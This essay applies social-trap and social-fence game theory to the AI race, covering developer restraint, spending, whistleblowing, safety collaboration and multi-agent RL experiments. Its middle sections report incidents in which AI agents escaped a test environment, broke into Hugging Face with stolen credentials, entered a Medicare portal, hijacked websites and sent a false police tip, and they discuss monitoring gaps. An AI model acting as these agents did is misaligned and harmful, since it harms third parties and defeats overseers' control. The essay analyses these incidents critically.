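The argument starts from the assumptions of people who favour racing, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. But a country that saw its rival getting close would then have a reason to attack the rival's data centres. An AI able to defeat a superpower's army would be extremely dangerous if its makers lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the handful of people in charge would have the same advantage over their own country, and could end its democracy. So each side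 would rather not build superintelligence, provided the other side doesn't either. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or a stag hunt.

The two games differ only in the value of racing alone. The table lists the payoffs, with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's two versions above Katzke and Futerman's. The two papers use different units, so payoffs can be compared only within a row.

| | Both hold back | I race alone | Both race | I hold back alone |
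|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, as advocates of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revision | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the bottom row, let q be the probability that the other side holds back. Holding back is worth 10q, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, so holding back is better whenever q is above one in nine. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 instead of 10, q would have to be above one in two. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

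In the middle row, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reduced the value of a mutual race because of its dangers, and the value of racing alone because the winner might not get far enough ahead to dominate anyone. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But racing is still exactly as good as holding back if the other side holds back, and better if the other side races, so a developer should race if it thinks there is any chance the other side will.

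Their conclusion needs a separate argument that the two choices are linked. If my racing frightens my rival into racing, I can't treat its behaviour as fixed. Suppose my rival has a 70% chance of holding back if I do, but only a 30% chance if I race. Then holding back is worth 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 to me, and racing is worth 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6. So the case for restraint in this version depends on how strongly each side responds to the other, which is a hard empirical question.

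A trust dilemma doesn't guarantee that developers will be careful, as Han and colleagues' simulations show. At a disaster risk of 75% and a speed of 1.5, ignoring the small payments during the race, two careful developers share the prize and get 0.5 each. A developer that rushes against a careful rival gets 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375, less than it would have got by being careful. If both rush, they get about 0.19 each, and a careful developer facing a reckless one gets almost nothing. These payoffs make the race a trust dilemma, yet recklessness still spread to about 81% of the population. A developer in this position has to be more than 60% sure that its rival will be careful before being careful is the better choice.

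*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a working paper, takes the opposite view to Katzke and Futerman. It lists five conditions for what it calls a structural tragedy: several independent actors, a choice that harms others, a higher payoff for defecting whatever the others do, a worse result for all if all defect, and agreements that are hard to enforce. The third and fourth are the two halves of the inequality. Dasdan finds all five in AI development. But a trust dilemma lacks the third condition, so anyone who thinks that racing alone is a bad choice will reject the diagnosis on that ground.

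Both sides may be right about different races. Katzke and Futerman's argument is about governments and a weapon that could end a rival's independence. A company that releases a better chatbot gets customers and investment even if its competitors hold back, so the gain from racing alone seems real for ordinary commercial progress. That gain could disappear near the point where a model might escape its developer's control. This is dangerous because nobody knows where that point is, and a company would reach it after years of being rewarded for speed.

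The distinction also affects how the race fits Platt's typology. In a prisoner's dilemma, a reward (RP+) draws each developer in, whereas in a trust dilemma only fear of the others does. Avoiding a worse loss then has to count as the reward, and the failure to take the first step of trusting the other side looks more like a fence than a trap.

Rendall and colleagues name three risks of a race between the United States and China: being overtaken, starting a war and losing control of AI. Only the last two clearly count towards a group trap. If China overtakes the United States, China gains what the United States loses, much as in a transfer between herdsmen. A war or an uncontrollable AI would hurt both countries. Loss of control is the better example of h, since it wouldn't matter much whose AI it was.

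They also doubt that the two countries are racing to superintelligence yet. China does not publicly behave as though it is, and the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, which would be odd in a race for survival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum made a similar point in 2025, when researchers still moved freely between laboratories and countries and many leading models were free to download. But in a trust dilemma, a false belief that the other side is racing is enough to start a race. President Trump declared in 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a government that hears this often enough may conclude that it should start racing.

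None of this shows that the companies aren't racing. They can compete fiercely with one another inside one country, whatever Beijing does.

### The dollar auction and AI spending

The dollar auction, which Platt also puts in the commons class, is a party game that looks a lot like an investment boom. The host auctions a dollar to the highest bidder, with bids starting at five cents and rising five cents at a time. But the two highest bidders both have to pay their bids.

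The bidding has two turning points. The first comes when your opponent has bid 50 cents against your 45. If you then bid 55, the host collects more than a dollar, so the two of you together lose money. The second comes when your opponent bids a dollar against your 95 cents. If you stop, you lose 95 cents, but if you bid $1.05 and win, you lose only five. So you bid again, and so does your opponent. In one test with play money, members of an academic games group bid the price up to $4 before they got tired of it.

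The game has no natural end because the next bid always looks equally good. Raising a bid from 95 cents to $1.05 costs ten cents more and might win a dollar, and the same is true of raising it from $3.95 to $4.05. Each time, the bid makes sense if there is more than about a 10% chance that the other person will give up, so the bidding can continue even if both people ignore the money they have already spent.

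AI spending has some of this character. In January 2026, Meta told investors it expected capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion that year, up from about $72 billion in 2025. Executives' reasons for spending also sound like a bidder's. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in a September 2025 interview that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow was the bigger risk. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent company Alphabet, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting.

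But Pichai gave a second reason that doesn't fit the auction. He said that if Google built too much, it could use the infrastructure for other things. A losing bid in the auction buys nothing, whereas a company that comes second in AI still has its data centres, models and customers. The chips age quickly, so some of the money is lost, but the company is still much better off than the auction's loser. The auction's prize is also fixed at a dollar, whereas if AI turns out to be useful enough, several companies could spend enormous sums and all make a profit.

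Zuckerberg's reason also differs from the bidder's at the second turning point. The bidder at 95 cents knows that the dollar is no longer worth the price and bids to reduce a loss. Zuckerberg still thought the prize was worth more than he would spend on it. He was describing a large but ordinary gamble, which would have made sense to him even if he had spent nothing earlier.

Evidence of a dollar auction would be a company lowering its estimate of what AI will earn and then raising its spending anyway, because stopping would leave it with nothing to show for the billions it had already spent. Statements that the prize is huge aren't evidence of this, and neither are rising budgets, which are just as consistent with rising expectations.

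The first turning point is easier to imagine. Together, the companies could spend more than the industry will ever earn, even though each expects to be among the winners. That would be a commons trap for them and their shareholders, but their customers might benefit greatly, as they do in a price war.

Platt thought the most important escape was a side agreement. When the bidding is at 25 cents, you can say to your opponent, "You take the dollar and split the profit with me", and you both gain. AI companies can't easily do this, partly because they fear antitrust law. Platt also thought it helped to warn people about the game beforehand. This seems unlikely to help AI companies much, since their executives already talk openly about the risk of overspending.

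### Can one or two developers end it?

The inequality shows when Platt is right that "one or two heroes" can't end a commons trap. If m developers hold back together while the rest race, each of the m gives up g and avoids mh, so they benefit only if mh is greater than g. In the example where g is 3 and h is 1, four of the five developers would have to hold back, and the fifth would do best of all by continuing to race. If g were 1.5, two developers would benefit from holding back together, although the other three would still be racing.

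In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, heroes who drop out don't end the race, but they make it somewhat safer for everyone else. With μ = 1, e = 1 and five teams that don't know anyone's capability, the risk of disaster is 80%. It falls to 75% if one team drops out and to 67% if two do. This assumes that nobody replaces the teams that leave and that their best engineers don't join a rival.

In some cases, holding back may achieve nothing. If one reckless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, the outcome depends almost entirely on the least careful one. Rendall and colleagues refer to this problem as the unilateralist's curse.

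The companies' safety policies suggest that they mostly agree with Platt, though OpenAI did once promise to be a hero of sorts. Its 2018 charter, which Askell and colleagues quote, said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it, so the promise covers only a rival that OpenAI trusts.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, say publicly that it was relaxing its requirements, and judge that doing so would not add much to the overall danger. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

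Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar clause in 2025. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a dangerous level of capability without proper ones, on the grounds that this would add little to a risk that already existed. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy to separate the measures it plans to take whatever others do from stricter ones it recommends to the whole industry. This roughly matches the division between what one herdsman can do alone and what works only if everybody joins in.

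These clauses are good evidence of what the companies believe, but they don't prove that the belief is correct. The belief is also convenient for a company that wants to go faster.

Conditional promises can make a race safer or more dangerous. Han and colleagues' conditional developer behaves a lot like these policies, and it kept long races fairly safe. A rival has less to gain from relaxing its safeguards if it knows you will then relax yours. But one bad actor can also release all the others from their promises. If each of five developers has a 90% chance of keeping its safeguards, and a single failure frees the rest, the chance that all the safeguards hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. And according to Han and colleagues' results, the threat of copying a rival comes too late in a short race.

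The wording is also a problem. Askell and colleagues warn that it may be unclear whether a company is keeping to an agreement. "Comparable safeguards" leaves a lot of room for argument, and the company that would benefit from relaxing its rules decides what counts as comparable.

### A risk that everyone has heard about

In 2023 the heads of three leading AI companies, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. If the developers knew the danger and went ahead, Platt's exclusion for business risks may apply, in which case the race is not a trap.

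This seems right for the financial risk. Investors who buy shares in an AI company know that the boom may end badly, and they are paid for taking that risk if it doesn't. If they lose their money, they are in much the same position as the owner of a failed restaurant.

The risk of catastrophe is different because the race itself creates the bad alternative. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, which it considers just as bad. A government that cares only about its own survival will accept the 10% risk. China can reason the same way. Each country then knowingly accepts a risk that is sensible only in comparison with what the other might do. If both had held back, neither would have had to accept any risk.

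A restaurant owner isn't in this position, because the threat of someone else opening a worse restaurant doesn't force anyone to open one. So Platt's exclusion must be qualified for group traps. Knowing about a risk rules out a trap only if the actor would still take the risk when the others were willing to stop.

This gives a way to test what AI leaders say. If a chief executive who warns of catastrophe would sign an agreement to slow down, provided it bound every competitor and inspectors could check compliance, the company is in a trap. If the executive would refuse because the expected profits or benefits are worth the danger, the company is gambling. Signing a statement in 2023 suggests a trap, but the signatories gave up almost nothing by doing so. It would be much better evidence if a company lobbied for binding limits on itself and its rivals, at some cost to its own sales.

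## Social fences: safety work that nobody does first

Safety work can go undone because the first step is unpleasant. In a missing-hero fence, one person or company would be enough to do the work, but nobody does it. For example, an employee could report that a test is unsafe, or a company whose agent has broken into a website could tell the owner. In a commons fence, the work isn't worthwhile for a developer unless several others join in, as with a shared programme of safety research that nobody funds.

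### The mattress and the Genovese murder

In Schelling's example, a mattress falls off a station wagon on a summer Sunday evening, as thousands of cars drive home from Cape Cod on a two-lane road. Each driver who reaches it waits for a gap in the oncoming traffic and steers round it, and the queue grows for miles. Drivers far back don't know what is holding them up, and those who have got past no longer have a reason to care. Only the drivers close to the mattress can move it, but they have already waited a long time, Platt writes, and "are damned if" they will spend several more minutes, perhaps in danger, doing so.

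A driver who moved it would gain nothing, since steering round it is quicker. Only the cars behind would benefit. In other missing-hero cases the hero also gains, but would gain more if somebody else did the work.

When Platt told this story to an Englishman, the man replied that any English driver would have moved the mattress, because the English learn as children to take the lead in such cases. Platt also remembered a caravan of mostly Mormon students in Utah who kept getting out to push one another's cars up an icy mountain road. Upbringing can apparently make people willing to act first, but Platt thought the danger mattered too, since people in both Sicily and America are reluctant to testify against the Mafia.

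Later research has undermined Platt's other example, the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. In the version Platt repeats, more than 30 neighbours watched from their windows and none called the police. Manning, Levine and Collins (2007), in *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, compared this story with the trial evidence and found nothing to support it. Only a few of the trial witnesses had seen Genovese with her attacker, and only for moments. A neighbour's shout drove him away from the street, and the second attack took place inside a building, where hardly anyone could have seen it. One resident later swore that his father had telephoned the police after the first attack.

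If he did, the case had a hero, and what went wrong was that nobody acted on the call.

An experiment inspired by the murder provides better evidence that people leave a rescue to one another. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom from separate rooms until one voice, a recording, seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought they alone could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were. The victim may not have been any worse off in the larger group, though. If five listeners each have an independent 31% chance of acting, the chance that at least one does is about 84%.

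### The volunteer's dilemma

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann turned this situation into a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Any of N actors can give up K to provide something worth U to each of them, where K is less than U. One volunteer is enough, and a second would give up K without adding any benefit. So each actor wants somebody else to volunteer, but would rather do it than have nobody do it.

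Suppose each actor stays out with probability q. Someone who volunteers gets U − K for certain. Someone who stays out gets U unless all N − 1 others stay out too, which is worth U(1 − q^(N−1)) on average. The two are equally good when q^(N−1) = K/U. At that point nobody has a reason to change, so

q = (K/U)^(1/(N−1))

and the probability that all N stay out is

q^N = (K/U)^(N/(N−1)).

If volunteering costs a fifth of what it brings each person, the results are:

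| Number of actors | Chance that a given actor volunteers | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 38 | 4% | 19% |

Each person becomes much less likely to act as the group grows, roughly as Darley and Latané found. In this model the group's risk of failure also rises, but never above K/U, which is 20% here. The burden of acting matters more than the size of the group. With five actors, the chance that nobody volunteers is 2% if K/U is 0.05 and 53% if it is 0.6.

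The formula assumes that the actors are all alike and can't talk to one another. If everyone knows whose job it is, that person volunteers and the others stay out, which is also an equilibrium. The formula doesn't cover the mattress either, because moving it is more trouble than it's worth to the driver, so a purely selfish driver would leave it there even on an empty road.

### Employees who raise concerns

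When an engineer notices a dangerous test, several others have often noticed it too. If one of them reports it, everyone at the company may benefit, but the one who reports it may lose a promotion or a job. This looks like a volunteer's dilemma, provided that one report is enough to get the test changed.

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter about the incident from twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives. According to the letter, which cites the New York Times, two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, and the executives replied that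 the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

Two people had volunteered, but the trouble continued. Only the executives could change the tests, and the reward for shipping on time kept them from doing so, which is closer to a social trap than to a social fence. OpenAI later said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the breach. Better monitoring might therefore have prevented the breach, although a monitor built after an accident will naturally do well on that accident.

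In October 2026, OpenAI fired three researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and on making its models follow human intentions. The dismissals bear on what happens to people who speak to outsiders. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, two safety organisations that OpenAI had allowed to examine its internal records of the incident.

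The three say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. Korbak says the only reason the company gave him, and only verbally, was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni says he heard in his exit call that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety groups. Wang says the company fired her for accessing an executive's email. She says she had once needed access to the inbox for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it. Balesni called the firings "pretextual" and invited OpenAI to put any specific concerns in writing.

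OpenAI says an investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that each of the three safety researchers it fired had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but the statement did not describe what the three had done.

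OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert. The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. People use disappearing messages to hide leaks but also for ordinary privacy, so the setting is consistent with both accounts, and messages that have disappeared can't show which is true.

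OpenAI's motive matters a great deal for judging the company, but less for deciding whether there is a fence, because expecting punishment is enough to create one. Even if OpenAI's account is completely accurate, its remaining staff still have to guess which conversations with METR are safe, because they can't tell from the public statements. OpenAI assured them in an internal memo that "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns", but that gives an employee who suspects otherwise little reason to change their mind. A detailed explanation might reassure them more, though it could also expose the information OpenAI was trying to protect, or be unfair to the three.

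The researchers say they fear the company's communications about their dismissals have already chilled open disagreement. Their fear is reasonable, and they knew the company well, but they also have a dispute with it. Confirming it would require knowing what the remaining employees did afterwards. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that OpenAI pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" when insiders at AI companies asked for better whistleblower protection. If that hotline received fewer safety concerns after October 2026 while incidents did not become rarer, a social fence would be the likely explanation. Even a modest change in what people expect could matter. Suppose all five members of a team notice the same fault, and the personal harm each expects from reporting it rises from one-fifth to three-fifths of the benefit each would get from the report. Diekmann's formula then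 raises the chance that nobody reports it from 13% to 53%.

Employees take less risk when they speak out together, because a company can fire three people much more easily than several hundred. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for a slowdown in the most advanced development. But no single signatory or employer could bring about that slowdown, so the letter is weak evidence about whether individuals will report a fault in their own laboratory.

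### Incidents that companies report late

A company that discovers a break-in by its own agent may be the only one that knows. Telling the victim helps it close the hole, and publishing the details helps other developers avoid the same mistake, but the company faces the headlines, lawsuits and letters from Congress. If no one else knows, the company is the only possible volunteer, so responsibility isn't spread over a group as it was in the intercom experiment. If it doesn't disclose the break-in, the reason is that it expects disclosure to hurt it more than help it, as with the driver nearest the mattress.

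OpenAI's breach of an Australian government system looks at first like a social fence. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that a research model entered a restricted portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI told the agency that runs it on 10 September, 84 days later. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had reached any individual patient's records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken too long.

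Those 84 days are counted from the event, though, and a company can't withhold something it hasn't noticed. OpenAI spent part of that summer reviewing its agents' past activity and notifying organisations as it found problems. The 84-day interval would be the same whether OpenAI found the Medicare entry in early September and disclosed it within days, or found it in June and kept quiet for nearly three months.

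Slowness after discovery doesn't prove that a company was protecting itself, either. Somebody has to work out what the agent did, find the right person to tell and get a lawyer to approve the message. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays in Canberra too. These suggest that ordinary administration can account for much of a delay, though they don't rule out avoidance, since governments dislike embarrassment as much as companies do.

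A more suspicious case involves a German website that OpenAI's agents had hijacked. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote that outside researchers think OpenAI knew about this by June and took steps to cut off access. The office asked when the company learned that its agents might have used other sites to coordinate, and why it had not disclosed the incidents. If the researchers are right, OpenAI knew enough to act privately but said nothing in public, so late detection would not excuse its silence. It would still be unclear whether the company was avoiding a scandal or keeping a weakness secret until it had been fixed.

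A company that withholds information after people have asked for it at least knows that they want it. On 2 September, Representative Casar's office (2026) told OpenAI that its answers about the July incidents were insufficient and that it had failed to release the logs he had requested. But logs may contain trade secrets or personal data, so a refusal could also have more than one motive.

Anthropic was also late to report an incident. In July 2026, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, October 2026) reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The police site had marked the tip as spam, so earlier notice would probably not have saved much police work. The complaint also treats detection and reporting as a single delay.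 A company can't report what its agents send if it doesn't look, and better monitoring would shorten that part of the delay even if the company had no reluctance to report.

Evidence of a social fence would be a record of someone at the company proposing to tell the victim and someone else refusing because of the publicity. It would also help to show that a developer regularly announced harmless incidents within a week of finding them and damaging ones after three months, because difficult paperwork would not explain the difference. The delays in these incidents were long, but no evidence of either kind has come out, so it is too early to call them avoidance.

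### Work that several developers have to share

Suppose each of five developers can pay 3 for a piece of safety research that is worth 1 to every one of them, including the one that pays. One developer's results then look like this:

| Other developers that contribute | Result of not contributing | Result of contributing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |

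If all five developers contribute, each gains 2. But a developer is always 2 better off leaving the research to the others, and a lone contributor loses 2. As in the race, at least four developers must act together for each of them to gain.

Askell and colleagues explain why customers may not make up the loss. Most buyers can't judge for themselves how safe a complicated AI system is, so they won't pay much extra for a safer one. They also have less reason to care if a failure mainly hurts people who never bought the product. Askell and colleagues give the example of facial recognition, which Microsoft worried people would use to invade privacy. A company that built in safeguards would bear the expense alone, so Microsoft asked for regulation requiring every company to add them.

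They also list five conditions that make cooperation between companies more likely: the companies trust one another, they all gain a lot if everyone cooperates, they all lose a lot if no one does, a company that cooperates alone loses little, and a company that cheats gains little. In the table, a lone contributor loses 2, and a developer that stays out while four others pay gets 4 instead of 2. Lowering the cost of the research from 3 to 1.5 would reduce both the lone contributor's loss and the gain from staying out to 0.5.

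Not all shared safety work has payoffs like these. Once one company invents and publishes a good test, the others can use it. Anthropic's early test for sycophancy is an example. If a company gains more from such research than it spends, it has reason to do the work without any cooperation from the others.

Developers have done some safety work jointly. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards switched off, and both published the results in August. OpenAI's account, *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (2025), reports that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of whether models make up facts, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused far less often and gave more wrong answers. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models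 to help simulated users with harmful requests.

Under the payoffs in the table, two contributors would each have lost 1, so the real payoffs must have been better. The models were already public, which kept the risk low for both sides. The testing was also an exchange. A company can't stop a rival from using general research it funds, but it can refuse to start testing a partner's model until the partner starts too. Exchanges like this can overcome a social fence, at least for work that two companies can trade.

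Developers can also go first on outside inspection. Anthropic moved to give outside evaluators more access before other developers had agreed to do so, and on 12 September 2026 Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would follow. The announcement came after the Hugging Face break-in, and public pressure may explain it better than Anthropic's example. Still, the drawbacks of giving more access did not stop OpenAI from committing to it.

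### Does antitrust law keep them apart?

Companies often cite antitrust law as a reason for not working together on safety. It forbids competitors from making agreements that harm customers, and a meeting between rivals to discuss slowing down could look like such an agreement.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders entered an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

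The two chief executives reached different conclusions about the same law. Perhaps Anthropic's lawyers are more cautious, or the two men had different kinds of work in mind. Courts are much harder on an agreement to release models more slowly, which takes something away from customers, than on a joint test of two models, which doesn't. Since the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, US courts have had to weigh the benefits of a joint research venture against its harms. If the venture registers with the government, anyone who sues it successfully gets only their actual losses instead of three times as much.

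So antitrust law is probably a barrier to joint restraint but hardly one to joint research. The 2025 tests support this, because OpenAI and Anthropic ran them and published the results without any waiver. A developer that blames antitrust law for not sharing a safety test should have to explain why those two could. The law is a better excuse for not agreeing to a slowdown, and developers can now point to a lawsuit, although the suit is only an allegation and concerns what the executives said in public.

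In November, the US Chamber of Commerce published antitrust experts' answers to a question about this in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their answers fit the idea that uncertainty about the law is a larger obstacle than the law itself, but the experts may simply dislike exemptions, which companies could abuse to fix prices or keep out newcomers. Platt lists the Sherman Act, the foundation of US antitrust law, among the ways societies have got out of traps, because it stopped the growth of monopolies. It would be unfortunate if the same law kept companies from making a useful agreement, but a waiver broad enough to remove every legal worry could let monopolies grow again.

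A company's request for a waiver doesn't prove that fear of the law is holding it back. Asking is easy, and a company that would rather not slow down can be content to wait for an answer. Regulators could find out whether the fear is real by publishing guidance that clearly allows certain safety talks and seeing whether the talks begin within a few months. If they don't, something else is holding companies back.

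### One game with two names

If holding back in the race counts as contributing and speeding up counts as not contributing, the table of contributions has the same figures as the table for five racing developers, with the rows reversed and 2 added to every entry. The 2 appears only because the race sets the score at 0 when everyone holds back, while the research example sets it at 0 when nobody contributes. Adding the same amount to every result can't change what a selfish player should do.

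A commons trap and a commons fence have the same payoffs. Developers' failure to restrain themselves jointly is the same problem as the race, so it shouldn't count again as a fence. Shared research and joint testing are separate cases, because developers could fail to fund them even without a race.

Dawes made the same comparison with two games. In the "take some" game, played with red and blue poker chips, a selfish player takes money from the others. In the "give some" game, each of five players can keep $8 or give $3 to each of the other four. Each player gets $12 if all give and $8 if all keep, but a player is always $8 better off keeping, whatever the others do. Dawes compared taking to pollution and giving to paying for a public good. In both games, each extra cooperator raises everyone else's payoff by a fixed amount, and defecting always earns a fixed amount more than cooperating.

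Dawes reports, from work by Henry Hamburger, that games of this type can be broken down into prisoner's dilemmas. In the give-some game, each player can be treated as playing a separate game with each of the other four, either keeping $2 or giving the other player $3. If both give, each gets $3. If both keep, each gets $2. If only one gives, the keeper gets $5 and the giver gets nothing. Someone who keeps while all four others give earns 4 × $5 = $20, as in the original game.

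If people responded only to payoffs, they would cooperate equally often in both versions. Experiments have found differences, but not always in the same direction. In *Choice Behavior in Social Dilemmas*, Brewer and Kramer (1986) had people either take from a shared pool or give to one, with the same payoffs either way. People kept more for themselves when they had to give (the fence) than when they could take (the trap), which supports Platt's distinction. They seem to have felt a contribution as a loss, and to have minded it more than passing up a gain of the same size.

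James Andreoni's *Warm-Glow versus Cold-Prickle* (1995) suggests the opposite, since people in its experiment evidently found doing good more attractive than avoiding harm. Groups of five divided tokens between a private account and a group account over ten rounds. Some were told that putting tokens in the group account would benefit the other members, and others that putting them in the private account would hurt the other members. The payoffs were identical. People put about 34% of their tokens into the group account when told about the benefit, and about 16% when told about the harm.

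Both results may be correct, because Andreoni changed only the description of the side effects, while Brewer and Kramer changed whether the money started with the players or in the pool. Neither result shows that fences are generally worse than traps, or the reverse. They do show that the description matters, which the mathematics of the game alone can't explain. The players were individuals with small sums at stake, and wording might sway a company's finance department less.

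### What avoided actions never teach

A behaviourist can answer that the two games differ in what the players learn over time, even when the payoffs match. A company that speeds up sees the results every quarter, while one that avoids joint research learns nothing about what it would bring. If the research has become cheaper or the lawyers less worried, the company won't notice because it isn't trying, so the fence can remain long after the original deterrent has gone.

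Jerker Denrell and James March described the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001). They named it after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never do so again, but won't sit on a cold one either.

Suppose a company loses 4 from a joint safety project half the time, because of a leak or a quarrel, and gains 6 the other half, for an average gain of 1. Each company repeats the project only while its own total is above zero. Half of them lose 4 on the first attempt and give up. Of those that gain 6, a quarter then lose twice in a row and also give up. After three rounds, 62.5% of the companies have abandoned a project with a positive average return, and they get no further experience that could correct their mistake. A company whose first impression is too good keeps trying, so it learns the project's real value.

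Denrell and March found that the bias shrinks when people learn slowly or forget their bad experiences. But slow learners also take longer to give up things that really are bad. For example, a company that ignored all its bad experiences with partners would stay in some terrible partnerships.

Platt's traps and fences differ in a way that can be tested. If the reward in a trap is removed, the actor keeps repeating the behaviour without being rewarded, so the behaviour should eventually fade. Removing the penalty in a fence need not change anything, because the actor avoids the behaviour and never learns that the penalty has gone. An OpenAI employee who now avoids outside researchers, for example, won't discover whether a careful conversation with METR would have been acceptable. Similarly, if regulators publish clear antitrust guidance but companies still don't meet, the cause could as easily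 be old caution as a hidden wish to keep racing. One way to tell would be to get the companies to meet once, perhaps at a government's invitation, and see whether they continue.

The effect should be weaker for companies than for cats. A cat can learn only from its own experience, but a company can also read a legal opinion, ask a regulator or watch what happens to a competitor. If one developer held safety talks openly and was not punished for it, all the others would learn something they could not learn by staying away. But that developer would bear the legal risk alone, so the problem of who goes first remains. The four defendants in the September lawsuit may partly fill this role involuntarily, because every developer would learn from a ruling how much its leaders can safely say about slowing down.

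## Groups of deployed agents: shared resources and shared duties

AI researchers have built video games that model social traps and fences. Harvest is a trap in which agents pick apples that grow back more slowly the fewer remain. Cleanup is a fence in which no apples grow until an agent leaves the orchard to clean the water supply. The players are small, initially untrained neural networks whose parameters change in response to rewards, so "reinforcement" applies to them literally. Researchers have since tested language models in similar games, with their parameters fixed during play.

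### Apples and dirty water

The forerunner was Gathering, a two-agent game from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017). Each apple is worth one point, and an agent can temporarily remove its rival by hitting it twice with a beam. Firing earns no points, but agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce and removal lasted a long time. Apples grow back after a fixed delay however many the agents pick, so the agents can waste time fighting but can't destroy the supply.

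*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) describes a game in which agents can ruin a shared supply of apples. New apples grow faster where more apples remain nearby, and a patch that agents pick bare stays bare until the game restarts. An agent playing alone learned to leave enough apples to keep the patch growing, so an inability to learn restraint would not fully explain a group's failure to do the same.

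Groups did well at first, when the agents moved at random and apples were plentiful. Over about 900 games, they learned to head for the densest patches. Their growing skill then made the harvest collapse, lowering everyone's return. At the low point, around game 1,500, they collected fewer than half as many apples as when they had moved at random, and the orchard was bare about halfway through each game.

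This is a commons trap, because each agent did better by picking fast than by leaving apples for the others. Perolat and colleagues point out that even a clever agent that saw the problem couldn't have solved it by holding back alone. The reward shrank while the behaviour continued, as in a sliding reinforcer, but in Platt's examples of that trap the habit outlasts its reward, and here picking fast was still rewarded.

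The agents eventually escaped the trap by learning to shoot one another rather than by restraining themselves. Their beam removed the victim for 25 steps, so fewer agents were picking at any time, and the harvest recovered to slightly above its original level. With the beam disabled, they used the orchard much less sustainably. When only one agent out of twelve had a beam, it guarded a territory, harvested there sustainably and collected more than the rest.

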